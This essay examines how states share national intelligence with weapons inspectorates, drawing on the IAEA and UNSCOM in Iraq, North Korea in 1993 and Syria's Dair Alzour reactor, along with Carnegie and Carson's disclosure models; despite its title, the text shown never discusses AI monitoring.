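# Giving National Intelligence to International Inspectors: UNSCOM, the IAEA and a Future AI Monitoring Body

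## Why inspectors need national intelligence

An international inspectorate sends people to check whether states are keeping an agreement, usually one about weapons. Inspectorates employ no spies, so when a state hides something, their inspectors often learn where to look from the intelligence services of a few other states, as they did in Iraq in the months after the 1991 Gulf War. A state that passes on such information is a provider. A tip is a piece of that information that points inspectors to a site, person, purchase or document.

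In May 1991 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, made its first visit to Iraq under the ceasefire. As soon as the team left, Iraqi crews dug up large metal discs outside Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, and took them away, according to a former member of the agency's Iraq team (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Reconnaissance photographs of the digging reached the inspectors before their second visit.

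The provider could follow the discs from above, but it could not demand to see them at the gate, as the inspectors could. Davis and Kay, who were members of the second inspection team, describe two attempts in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. On 23 June guards turned the team away from a barracks at Abu Ghraib, and when Iraq let them in three days later the place was empty. On 28 June they arrived without notice at a military transport compound at Fallujah. The guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres round the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed its load. Davis and Kay write that Iraqi security men fired on the photographers, but the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM* mentions only warning shots in the air.

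The discs were magnet parts for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. On 7 July Iraq handed over a list of enrichment equipment that it had left out of its earlier declarations. Four days later the IAEA finished its *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), a report to the UN Security Council which concluded that Iraq had been running an undeclared enrichment programme. If the provider had published its own pictures, Iraq could have dismissed them as the claims of a wartime enemy, but it was harder to dismiss the findings of eighteen inspectors from eight countries whom it had formally agreed to admit.

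### The three inspectorates

States founded the IAEA in 1957. Its Director General reports to a Board of Governors from 35 member states. The Board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, whose decisions bind all UN members. The agency's ordinary work is safeguards, under which a state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks.

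In Iraq the agency had a second, much wider mandate. On 3 April 1991 the Security Council set the ceasefire terms in resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council gave the nuclear part to the IAEA, whose Director General, Hans Blix, set up an Action Team of a leader, three senior professionals and two clerks. Blix reported on Iraq to both the Council and his own Board, which on 18 July took up Iraq's breach of its safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1993).

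The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. According to the United Nations, the commission could designate any site for inspection, for the IAEA as well as for itself. Its inspectors could move without notice, take samples and photographs, copy records and interview people. Its chairman, first Rolf Ekéus of Sweden and from July 1997 Richard Butler of Australia, reported to the Council in writing twice a year and briefed it in between. Governments lent the commission experts, aircraft and equipment worth about twice what it spent in cash.

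UNSCOM's inspections stopped in December 1998, amid charges that American intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), by eleven votes to none with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The resolution left the mandate and the rights of access much as they were, but made the inspectors international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government (United Nations, *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)*, 1999). Blix, who had left the IAEA in 1997, became chairman and reported to the Council every three months. The Council closed UNMOVIC with resolution 1762 (United Nations, 2007), four years after the American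 and British invasion.

### What checks on declared sites missed

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA's inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year. Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store there, which together took up little more than a quarter of the grounds. Throughout the 1980s, Iraqi engineers were building and testing enrichment machines elsewhere on the site. The agency confirmed that Iraq had not diverted its declared material, and many people took this to mean that Iraq had no military programme, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*.

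The confirmation was almost correct. Iraq did cheat with safeguarded equipment, loading uranium into a fuel bundle meant only for display and extracting about three grams of plutonium from it. But its main programme used material and buildings it had never declared. Thorne puts the unreported natural uranium at nearly 400 tonnes, some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some a by-product of Iraqi fertiliser plants. Davis and Kay estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost between 5 and 10 billion dollars.

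Iraq's nuclear programme centred on a method of enriching uranium that the United States had used for its first bomb and then abandoned. A machine called a calutron fires a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, where the heavier isotope swings in a wider arc than the lighter one, so collectors can catch them separately. The machines need huge magnets and a great deal of electricity. Iraq built a plant for them at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, with room for 70 large separators. If all of them had run as designed, they would have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

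Only eight were running when the bombing began, and Iraq declared a total product of about 600 grams at an average enrichment of 4 per cent. Estimates of how close Iraq was to a bomb differ. Davis and Kay put it 18 to 30 months from having enough material, but concede that nobody knows whether the full plant would have worked. *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq*, a Los Angeles Times report on Kay's testimony to the US Senate in October 1991, put Iraq within a year of a crude weapon. Butler's estimate was six months, in an interview with Scoblic (1999) for *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*. These figures deserve little trust, but they all concern a programme that years of regular inspection had missed.

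Davis and Kay attribute the miss partly to the rules, under which safeguards applied to declared material and not to facilities. The IAEA could demand a special inspection elsewhere but had never done so, and no NPT member had asked for one in Iraq or supplied data to justify it. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, and Davis and Kay think it would probably have refused any intelligence it was offered. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it, but they must still choose which of a great many buildings to inspect.

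### Who finds and who tests

In *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes a division of labour between intelligence services and inspectorates. In his account, intelligence services are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of hidden work. Inspectorates have a legitimacy that the services lack, so states let them in, and they can confirm or disprove an allegation on the spot. By cooperating, an intelligence service may expose the people and techniques behind its information, and an inspectorate may lose the trust on which its access depends. Acton still considers the sharing critical to verification and wants more of it.

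The first two IAEA missions to Iraq come close to a test of whether inspectors need national intelligence. Before the first, the Action Team had only sanitised intelligence, from which the providers had removed anything that might reveal its source. It concerned a suspected enrichment programme using centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders). The inspectors found the declared reactor fuel, some of it buried in farmland, along with stripped buildings and burned records. At Tarmiya they noticed an electricity supply far too large for the transformer factory Iraq said it was. They could not say what any of this meant. Before the second mission they received the photographs of the discs and an Iraqi defector's account, and within a week of arriving they had their proof.

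The intelligence services and inspectors did not divide the work as neatly as Acton's scheme suggests, though. The services had also missed the calutrons, and Davis and Kay call this a major error by national agencies, the IAEA and independent experts, who had all dismissed the method. Part of the solution came from the inspectors' side, when veterans of the American wartime calutron project studied photographs that the first IAEA team had taken at Tarmiya. The tip and the inspection each helped explain the other.

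Kay told the senators that "without that data, we would not have been able to operate". He was arguing for intelligence sharing, and the committee had a non-proliferation bill before the Senate, but the contrast between the two missions supports his claim for 1991. But New Lines Magazine reports that tips helped most at the start and less as the teams came to know Iraq, and that Blix rated national intelligence the least useful of the inspectors' sources after 1998. Inspectors depend most on national intelligence when they are new to a country that is hiding a good deal.

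### Kinds of intelligence and how they mislead

Overhead images come from satellites and aircraft, part of what arms-control treaties call national technical means. They show movement and scale well. Butler told Scoblic of U-2 spy-plane pictures of about a hundred heavy trucks in the open desert, which Iraq flatly denied had ever been there. But overhead images show little of what happens under a roof. During the war, analysts took Tarmiya for a possible centrifuge or missile plant, and the first inspectors to walk through it ruled out both. The site also lacked the fences and air defences analysts would expect around a secret plant, because the whole surrounding district was a closed military zone. An inspected state can also change what the images show. At Tuwaitha, Iraqi crews bulldozed rubble from neighbouring buildings into the ones that mattered.

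Intercepted calls and messages can reveal orders, names and intentions, which photographs cannot. But intercepts are fragmentary and often in private shorthand, and the people speaking may be misinformed or suspect that someone is listening. Even accurate intercepts are hard for inspectors to use, because quoting one shows the inspected state which line is monitored, and the state can then stop using it.

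Defectors and agents (informants still in place) can explain what a building is for. A man who fled Iraq during the first IAEA mission said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project. His account made it much easier to connect the plant at Tarmiya with one of the same design 500 kilometres away at Ash Sharqat. Hussein Kamel, a senior member of the regime who defected in 1995, helped to reveal how systematically Iraq had concealed weapons from UNSCOM. But defectors' knowledge goes out of date once they leave. Blix complained that later defectors knew little of Iraq's current work and had an interest in telling intelligence services what they hoped to hear.

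Procurement records, such as orders, drawings and shipping papers, show what a state was trying to build and on what scale. Iraq had imported 240,000 magnet spacers for centrifuge motors, along with machines whose special fittings left little doubt about their purpose. But most equipment has several uses, and buyers can disguise what it is for. An Iraqi electricity authority ordered the iron cores for the calutrons from a European foundry in a rough shape chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi workshops machined them to their final form. Analysts can also suspect an innocent purchase, as the CIA did before the 2003 war when it wrongly concluded that aluminium tubes meant for rockets were centrifuge parts.

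Documents taken from inside a programme come closest to showing intent. In September 1991, intelligence led a team under Kay to two buildings in central Baghdad, where it found a progress report on the design of an implosion bomb, along with payrolls and organisation charts. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting the papers out. The inspectors knew where these documents came from because they had collected them themselves. Inspectors can seldom be as sure about copies of stolen papers that a provider hands over. They must rely on the provider for the chain of custody (the record of who has held a document since it was obtained), and a forger can imitate letterheads and signatures. The IAEA faced this problem in 2003 with forged papers about uranium from Niger, and for a decade with documents on Iran's alleged weapons work.

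### Three dangers

An inspectorate that takes tips may become a cover for spying, may be deceived, and may find its conclusions serving a provider's policy.

According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, called Kay a CIA agent three months after the discovery at Fallujah. Iraq had every reason to say so, but the weapons specialists on the teams did come from the five states with recognised nuclear arsenals. Hardly anyone else knows what a bomb programme looks like, and people with that training have usually worked with secrets for their own governments. Butler told Scoblic that members of his staff were leaking reports to the governments that had sent them, though he said he didn't mean the Americans. Even an honest inspection gives a government information that could help it choose bombing targets.

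The inspected state deceives inspectors by hiding some things and staging others. An intelligence provider may also pass on a falsehood, either deliberately or because a defector or forger has fooled its own analysts. Because the provider removes details that would identify its source, inspectors may be unable to tell two independent reports from one report that two services have passed on. They need corroboration from an independent source, and their own access to sites is the surest way to get it.

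The last danger is that tips can be selective even if they are all true. A provider decides which states to give tips about, and it has little reason to give any about its friends. An inspectorate that follows these tips may end up with accurate findings on the provider's adversaries and none on anyone else. When the Security Council set up UNMOVIC, the Russian representative warned against letting its work become politicised, and China's complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council and acted without its authorisation. Both governments had their own reasons to shield Iraq, but they were also permanent members of the Council, and the inspectors needed their votes for it to act on any findings.

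## What the providing state decides to share

A government that learns of a hidden weapons site must decide whether to tell anyone, whom to tell and when, and how much of the evidence to hand over.

### Whether to tell

Proof that another state is breaking a treaty can lead to sanctions or an inspection, and it may deter other states from cheating. But disclosing the proof often reveals how a government obtained it. A published photograph or quoted intercept shows the violator what to guard next time. Governments call the people and techniques they are protecting "sources and methods".

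In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. A government faces one only if it would gain from exposing the violator but lose from letting others see the evidence. They call the gain an incrimination benefit and the loss an adaptation cost, because people change their behaviour once they know what the government can see. A government that would rather protect the violator has no dilemma and keeps quiet. If everyone already knows how the evidence was collected, the government can publish it.

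Disclosing intelligence can do serious harm by helping its targets adapt. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who had the mass graves destroyed and the evidence scattered. The United States won support in 1962 by publishing pictures of Soviet missiles in Cuba. But Carnegie and Carson, in a 2018 draft chapter for *Secrets in Global Governance*, quote a March 1963 memorandum in which the director of the CIA reported that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Governments often decide that the harm would be too great. In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading them about a secret weapons programme. They withheld the evidence, although they recognised that publishing it would help other states to stop the programme.

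Carnegie and Carson argue that instead of publishing its intelligence or staying silent, a state can give it to an international body, which tests the evidence in confidence and publishes only its conclusions. The state must trust the body to keep secrets, for example by storing them securely and limiting access to a short list of approved staff, and other states must trust the body's judgement. States could let the body collect secrets itself, but they have rarely done so, partly because it might one day use those powers against them.

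According to the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, the United States' unwillingness to share intelligence was a critical reason why the IAEA missed Iraq's bomb programme before 1991. This explains only part of the failure, because American analysts had also missed the calutrons.

### Whom to tell, and when

A government can limit the danger by telling only its closest allies, but their agreement may not be enough. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the IAEA's Board, where American officials might trust only Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia. If the Americans instead tell the Director General and a few of his staff, inspectors can test the claim and report what they find to all 35 members.

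An early tip gives inspectors the best chance of finding equipment in place. But the provider may still be unsure what it has found, and once inspectors ask about a site, the inspected state knows that someone has noticed it. A provider that waits may learn more about the people and suppliers involved, but it risks letting the inspected state finish the work or clear the site. Inspectors also need a legal right to enter the country before they can use a tip.

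### How much to hand over

With full documents, inspectors can compare dates, names and technical details with their own records and look for signs of forgery. Full documents also reveal the most about the source, since only a few people may have handled a particular copy.

A provider can instead let inspectors read the papers without keeping copies. The inspectors can take notes and judge whether the contents make sense, but they cannot test the papers in a laboratory or recheck a detail that becomes important later. The provider may also forbid them to show the material to the inspected state, as some did with documents on Iran's alleged weapons work.

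An oral briefing to a few senior officials leaves the inspection body with even less material. The officials hear the provider's interpretation along with its facts and may be unable to separate the two.

The most cautious provider gives only a location. Many methods could have produced the coordinates, so the inspected state learns little about the source when inspectors arrive. But the inspectors may not know what to look for, and if the site is empty, they can't tell whether the tip was wrong or came too late.

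Carnegie and Carson doubt that sanitised intelligence solves the dilemma. They argue that the details that identify a source are often the ones that make a claim usable, and that a state that shares only its conclusions may be suspected of manipulating its audience. Their argument is strongest for courts, which need the evidence itself to convict anyone. Inspectors with access to a site can use their own photographs and samples in place of the secret evidence, so a location alone is more useful to them than to a judge.

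Suppose, using invented numbers, that a providing state values confirming a violation at 100 and keeping its source at 80. The expected net value of sharing is then the chance of confirmation times 100, minus the chance of losing the source times 80.

| What the provider hands over | Chance of confirmation | Chance of losing the source | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail, weak protection | 60% | 40% | 60 − 32 = 28 |
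| Sanitised tip, weak protection | 35% | 5% | 35 − 4 = 31 |
| Full detail, strong protection | 60% | 10% | 60 − 8 = 52 |
| Sanitised tip, strong protection | 35% | 2% | 35 − 1.6 = 33.4 |

If the inspectorate protects sources poorly, the providing state does slightly better by sharing a sanitised tip than by sharing full detail. It gains 3 points by its own reckoning, but the inspectors' chance of confirming the violation falls from 60 to 35 per cent. If the inspectorate cuts the risk to the source to 10 per cent for full detail and 2 per cent for a tip, the state does much better by sharing full detail.

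The first result is close. If losing the source were worth minus 70 instead of minus 80, full detail would be the better choice even with weak protection, at 32 against 31.5. The example also assumes that the provider wants the violation confirmed. If the violator were an ally and confirmation were worth minus 50 to the provider, full detail would be worth minus 38 even with strong protection, and a sanitised tip minus 19.1. The provider would then do better to stay silent, which is worth 0.

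### Whether better protection brings more intelligence

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the idea on the IAEA. They collected new data on the intelligence states had disclosed to the agency and analysed all nuclear proliferation cases. In their draft chapter, they describe comparing the periods before and after an organisation acquires a system for protecting secrets. They found that after the IAEA strengthened its protection, states shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Based on their theory, they also expected the increase in sharing to be greatest for intelligence about the providers' rivals.

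The before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence of timing than of cause. The IAEA's reforms followed the Gulf War and the end of the Cold War, and Carnegie and Carson argue in the draft that the end of the Cold War made the reforms politically possible. The same events could have increased sharing directly. The discoveries in Iraq gave Washington a reason to offer intelligence and the agency a reason to accept it, regardless of how well the agency could protect secrets. These events could also explain some of the fall in suspected facilities, since war and inspections destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme. South Africa and Brazil ended theirs at about the same time for their own reasons.

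The data are also limited because researchers can count only the disclosures they know about, so an agency that becomes more open about receiving intelligence will appear to receive more of it. The number of suspected facilities depends on intelligence as well. More sharing could at first raise that number by uncovering more sites. A fall might mean that states were closing or avoiding secret plants, or just that fewer states wanted a bomb.

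Carnegie and Carson's other main example of intelligence sharing, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, has a similar problem. The tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential evidence, and American officials then supplied intelligence that helped it indict the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević. But the indictment came in May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia and Washington had new reasons to want it. Protecting the intelligence probably helped in both cases, since few services would hand an agent's report to an office that leaks. It is much less clear how much sharing would have increased without the political change.

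### Silence to protect a treaty

A government may also keep quiet because it fears what other states would do if they knew about the violation. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* (2018), argue that publicity can weaken a set of rules in two ways. Neighbours that feel threatened by the violator may break the rules to defend themselves. States that face no direct threat may conclude that cheating is common and brings little disgrace. The second idea comes from research on subjects such as tax, where people become more willing to cheat when they learn how many others do.

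Their model has three states: a violator, an enforcer that has seen the violation, and a third state that could also build a weapon. Let *b* be the third state's gain at home from having the weapon, *d* the extra security the weapon gives it if the violator is armed too, and Ω the value it places on complying. The difficult case is *b* < Ω < *b* + *d*, where the third state complies as long as it believes the violator is complying, and arms once it knows otherwise.

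The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply. If exposure and pressure would make the violator give up its weapon, the enforcer should reveal the violation, since both the violator and the third state will then comply. If the violator won't give up its weapon, revealing the violation would make the third state stop complying too, so the enforcer does better to hide it as long as hiding it has few drawbacks. Silence works only if the third state trusts the violator to begin with, because a state that already suspects its neighbour will arm anyway.

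Carnegie and Carson checked this against thirteen secret weapons programmes after 1967, using declassified American documents. They counted a disclosure as publicity even if Washington made it privately to another government or an international organisation. The United States hid five programmes, those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. In all five cases, American officials thought the violator was unlikely to yield and expected other states to react. The United States disclosed the other eight, including Brazil's. Officials did not expect Brazil to yield either, but they disclosed its programme because its main rival, Argentina, was already talking to it about nuclear matters.

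By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. American officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that the news would make other countries able to build nuclear weapons less willing to sign the NPT. In July Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapons secret. The New York Times reported on the weapons the next year. Officials had expected leaks, but hoped that enough doubt would remain to delay other countries' weapons by five to ten years.

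All thirteen cases fit the theory. This supports it but also calls for some caution, because Carnegie and Carson coded the cases themselves and had to judge from officials' papers what those officials had expected. They also concede that Washington had more than one reason to stay silent about Pakistan. The Israeli documents are still strong evidence for the motive, because they show officials at the time setting out the same reasoning in their own words.

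An inspectorate cannot remove this motive by guarding its files better. The IAEA can conceal where a tip came from, but if inspectors confirm it, the Director General has to tell the Board. A government that fears the finding, rather than exposure of its source, will not send the tip. Hiding violations may also lead other states to suspect that the enforcer is hiding more. In the online appendix to *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson also solve the model for a monitor that, like the IAEA, cannot hide violations, and they suggest that such a monitor could sometimes ease the suspicion.

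### North Korea, 1993

American intelligence was watching North Korea long before inspectors could act on a tip about it. By April 1984 the CIA had determined that a reactor under construction there would be able to make significant quantities of weapons-grade plutonium. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. Until then the IAEA had no right to check what the reactor had produced.

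North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel on a single occasion. The inspectors could test this with their own equipment. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel has spent in the reactor, so waste from a single batch should all have the same mix. According to *Presentations by David Albright*, the mix differed between two waste tanks. The inspectors also took environmental samples, which are surface wipes or soil analysed for traces of nuclear material, around the sealed boxes in which North Korean workers had handled the plutonium. By early 1993 the agency was convinced that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, though it could not tell which of two reactors the extra plutonium came from.

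American satellite images showed two sites near the reactor that seemed to be stores for nuclear waste, and signs that North Korean crews had tried to disguise them. If the inspectors could sample the waste, they might learn how much plutonium the country had separated. Blix, then the Director General, asked for a special inspection of both sites, and North Korea refused. On 22 February he showed the images to the Board in a closed session. Three days later the Board called on North Korea to admit the inspectors within a month.

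The United States risked little by letting Board members see the pictures. North Korea already knew that American satellites passed over it, and had disguised the sites for that reason. The Board also had the agency's own measurements. North Korea complained that the inspectors were using intelligence from an enemy state, but the mismatch in the waste came from samples the inspectors had collected themselves.

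In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Fourth Freedom Forum, an American foundation, describes the fear in Washington that South Korea and Japan would also build bombs if the North got one. In Carnegie and Carson's model, a government with that fear should publish only if it expects the violator to give way, and they classify North Korea as a case where American officials did expect compliance. North Korea later suspended its withdrawal, but the agreement it signed with the United States in October 1994 put off the special inspections, and inspectors never sampled the two sites. As the Arms Control Association notes, safeguards depend on the host country's consent. The early tip had helped inspectors show that the declaration was false and identify where the missing evidence probably was, but they never learned how much plutonium North Korea had. American estimates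 put it at up to one or two bombs' worth.

### Syria, 2007 to 2011

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syrian crews cleared the wreckage within weeks and put up a new building on the site. The United States had intelligence that the destroyed building was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, but did not share this with the IAEA until April 2008. American officials said they had held back because publicity might have provoked Syria to retaliate. The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, criticised Israel for the bombing and the United States for not telling the agency earlier.

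The material the Americans then released included photographs from inside the building. Before the raid, those pictures could have alerted Syria to an agent or a security breach, and a request for access would have warned it that somebody knew about the reactor. By April 2008 the building was gone, so the pictures could do much less harm but were also much less useful to inspectors.

Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. They found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought improbable. In 2009 the agency reported that Syria had not backed up its account of the building and that its lack of cooperation was severely impeding the investigation. Syria refused a second visit and would not let inspectors into three other places that the agency suspected were connected to the site.

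In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It relied on satellite images, information from member states and the traces it had found, because no reactor was left to examine. In June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and refer it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action.

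If the United States had told the IAEA in the spring of 2007, Syria might have refused entry as North Korea had. But Syria could not have moved the reactor quickly, and inspectors could have asked to see a standing building whose size, pipes and water supply Syria would have had to explain. Instead, the agency needed three years to conclude that the site had probably held a reactor. The delay in telling the agency was a poor choice for verification, but it made sense for Israel, which wanted to destroy the reactor before it held any fuel and without giving Syria time to negotiate or prepare air defences.

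### Motives that distort sharing

In both the North Korean and Syrian cases, the provider shared intelligence about a state it already opposed. Carnegie and Carson compare control over sharing to a spigot, which governments turn on and off to decide who comes under scrutiny. They assume that states will share intelligence about rivals but not about friends, partly because a friend's weakness harms their own security and partly because they can often change a friend's behaviour through private pressure.

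Their American cases support this only in part. The United States helped Iraq during its war with Iran in the 1980s, needed Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and was close to Israel. It hid all three countries' programmes. But it also hid India's, and it disclosed those of Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on it for their defence. Washington had more leverage over those two and expected them to yield. A provider may therefore stay silent to protect a friend or because it expects disclosure to achieve little. Inspectors would find it hard to tell which reason applied, and the American documents became public only decades later.

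A provider can also time an accurate tip to influence a vote. If the tip arrives a few days before the inspectorate's governing body meets, members may vote based on it before inspectors have tested it. In 1993 the Board saw the satellite images only three days before it voted, and Blix clearly hoped they would persuade it. The timing did little harm because the inspectors had spent months on their own measurements and had already asked to visit the sites. Without that work, the Board would have had to rely on the provider's account. A provider can usually defend late delivery by saying it had only just finished its own checks, and the inspectorate can seldom prove otherwise.

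Withholding intelligence is the hardest of these to detect. Carnegie and Carson imagine France giving a war crimes court evidence against one Serbian leader. Outsiders can see what France has given but cannot know what it holds on the others. An inspectorate can ask several governments about the same country, which helps if their interests differ and more than one of them has been monitoring it.

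## How intelligence services worked with UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991 to 1999

Soon after Rolf Ekéus took charge of UNSCOM in 1991, he wrote to many governments and asked for everything they knew about Iraq's banned weapons. He chose countries that had advanced weapons expertise, lay near Iraq or had old ties to it. Only the United States answered, he said in *Rolf Ekeus* (Krasno, 1998), an interview for a Yale University oral history. Other governments followed over the next few years as they came to trust the commission with secrets. Ekéus found that much of the early material arrived in finished packages, and that providers had often selected it to steer him in a direction that suited them. Until more governments contributed, he had little to compare it with.

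### Staff on loan

The commission also relied on governments for money and staff. It began as a panel of 21 experts with no permanent staff and no share of the regular UN budget. Contributions, especially from the US government, funded it until Iraqi oil sales began to pay for it around 1997, according to *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999). Its inspectors were scientists, soldiers and technicians on loan from more than 40 countries.

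*UNSCOM: A United Nations Intelligence Organization* (Jacobs, 1999), by a former chief inspector, describes how UNSCOM assembled its teams. Headquarters in New York set a team's objectives and listed the skills it needed, such as drug manufacturing, translation or searching computer files. It sent the list to the UN missions of friendly governments, whose foreign ministries found suitable people. UNSCOM rarely asked for anyone by name except to lead a team. When the members met, some of them, typically technicians, translators and logistics staff, chose not to mention their employer, and Jacobs did not ask.

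The commission could hardly have insisted on people without government ties. Its deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, was on loan from the US State Department (Sutterlin, 2000, *Interview with Charles Duelfer*). Duelfer pointed out to Crossette that the Red Cross has no chemical weapons experts. Six or seven countries supplied almost all of Ekéus's specialists in biological weapons. China refused to lend missile experts, and Ekéus thought this was because specialists who work together every day start comparing notes after a month or two and reveal national secrets.

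These loans also let governments see what the commission was doing. Ekéus told Gellman (Washington Post, 2 March 1999) that during one of the first inspections in 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington until he stopped them. Commission officials told Crossette that Iraq had been warned of early inspections, apparently by Russians. In 1998 Russia and France added political advisers to the headquarters staff, and colleagues from other countries believed the advisers' job was to watch and influence the commission's work.

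### The analysts and the U-2

Ekéus divided the commission's work between an operations unit, which planned the inspections, and the Information and Assessment Unit. The second unit combined information from governments with inspectors' findings and identified gaps for the next team to fill. Its analysts had spent years working out who had worked where, so they might recognise a name that a defector mentioned in passing, even if it meant nothing to a national service. Ekéus claimed that the commission came to know more about Iraq than any single government or intelligence agency. He was not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible because no other organisation could combine foreign intelligence with regular visits to Iraqi factories.

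The analysts' most useful pictures came from an American U-2 plane. Ekéus explains in Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000) that UNSCOM leased the plane and that its American pilot was formally under the commission's command. He thought Iraq might otherwise have hanged a captured pilot as a spy. His office gave Iraq about two days' notice of when and where the plane would enter and leave, but not of what it would photograph. If Iraq refused the notice, the United States would send the plane only with heavy fighter protection. Iraqi officials counted 434 flights in their complaint against the commission, *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*.

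Photo specialists on loan from governments studied the pictures in New York. They looked for double fences, new ventilation on a roof, unusual traffic and buildings with the same outline as a known weapons plant. UNSCOM then sent a helicopter for closer photographs and, if the site still looked suspicious, a ground team. Ekéus estimated that about nine in ten of these suspicions had innocent explanations.

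### What the help achieved

The most productive tip came from defectors and led Kay's team to the nuclear documents in central Baghdad in September 1991. Ekéus and Blix both hesitated to act on it because a surprise search there could endanger the inspectors. Ekéus made the final decision to go ahead.

The inspectors had strong suspicions of their own about biological weapons. Iraq denied having any and described Al-Hakam, a remote plant with a double fence and watchtowers, as a producer of chicken feed. Inspectors found animal cages there large enough for monkeys. The building drawings they requested were missing the part that would have shown the ventilation. Iraq had also imported expensive air filters, which its officials said farmers needed because of the smell of cows.

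Israel gave UNSCOM documents that helped to force an Iraqi official to admit the programme in 1995, according to JTA's *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession* (1998), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Without them, the inspectors might have had to clear Iraq. But JTA also reports that UNSCOM's biologists had already identified the secret purchasing office that seemed to be supplying the plant. Ekéus, speaking to Krasno at about the same time, credited his own experts and did not mention Israel. He also made a point of protecting the governments that helped him, so his omission of Israel is weak evidence of how much the documents mattered.

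Cooperation with Israel had begun by 1994. The news agency IPS, citing the Washington Post and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, named Brigadier General Yaakov Amidror as the source of Israeli information on Iraq's biological programme. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer on UNSCOM's staff, said that Ekéus had authorised his own close contacts with Israeli intelligence from that year. The Jerusalem Post's *How Israel Aided UN Inspectors in Iraq* reports that Ritter learned from the Israelis how the Special Republican Guard, which hid weapons from the inspectors, was organised. It also reports that he found them better than the Americans at reading American reconnaissance photographs. In September 1998 he said in Jerusalem that UNSCOM could not have tackled Iraq's concealment without Israel, the journal Disarmament Diplomacy reported. He may have had reason to overstate Israel's role, since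 he was a guest there and had just quarrelled with Washington, but the detail about the photographs makes his claim easier to believe. The newspaper reports of the arrangement gave Iraq support for its old claim that Israel, its worst enemy, was behind the inspections.

Tips were less useful against weapons that kept moving. Several sources and U-2 pictures suggested that convoys of ice-cream trucks were carrying weapons material around Iraq. UNSCOM caught some of the trucks in 1997 and found no chemicals in them, though Ekéus thought they had probably carried some earlier.

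Inspectors made one of their best finds in the autumn of 1996 by searching a collapsed bunker at the Muthanna chemical plant. Iraq had admitted to making only 25 grams of VX, a highly lethal nerve agent. A Dutch colonel took a team into the bunker, where unexploded bombs still lay, and they dragged out the former director's safe. Papers inside showed that Iraq had made 4,000 kilograms. Ekéus did not mention any tip when he told this story.

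### Why the inspectors wanted to listen

Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995 showed the commission how much Iraq had hidden. Iraq kept weapons and components moving, as it had done with its missile launchers during the war, and warned sites when inspectors were on the way. Ekéus set up a team under a Russian and a Briton to study the concealment. If the team could hear the warnings, it might learn who gave the orders and which Iraqi units moved the items, even when a search found nothing.

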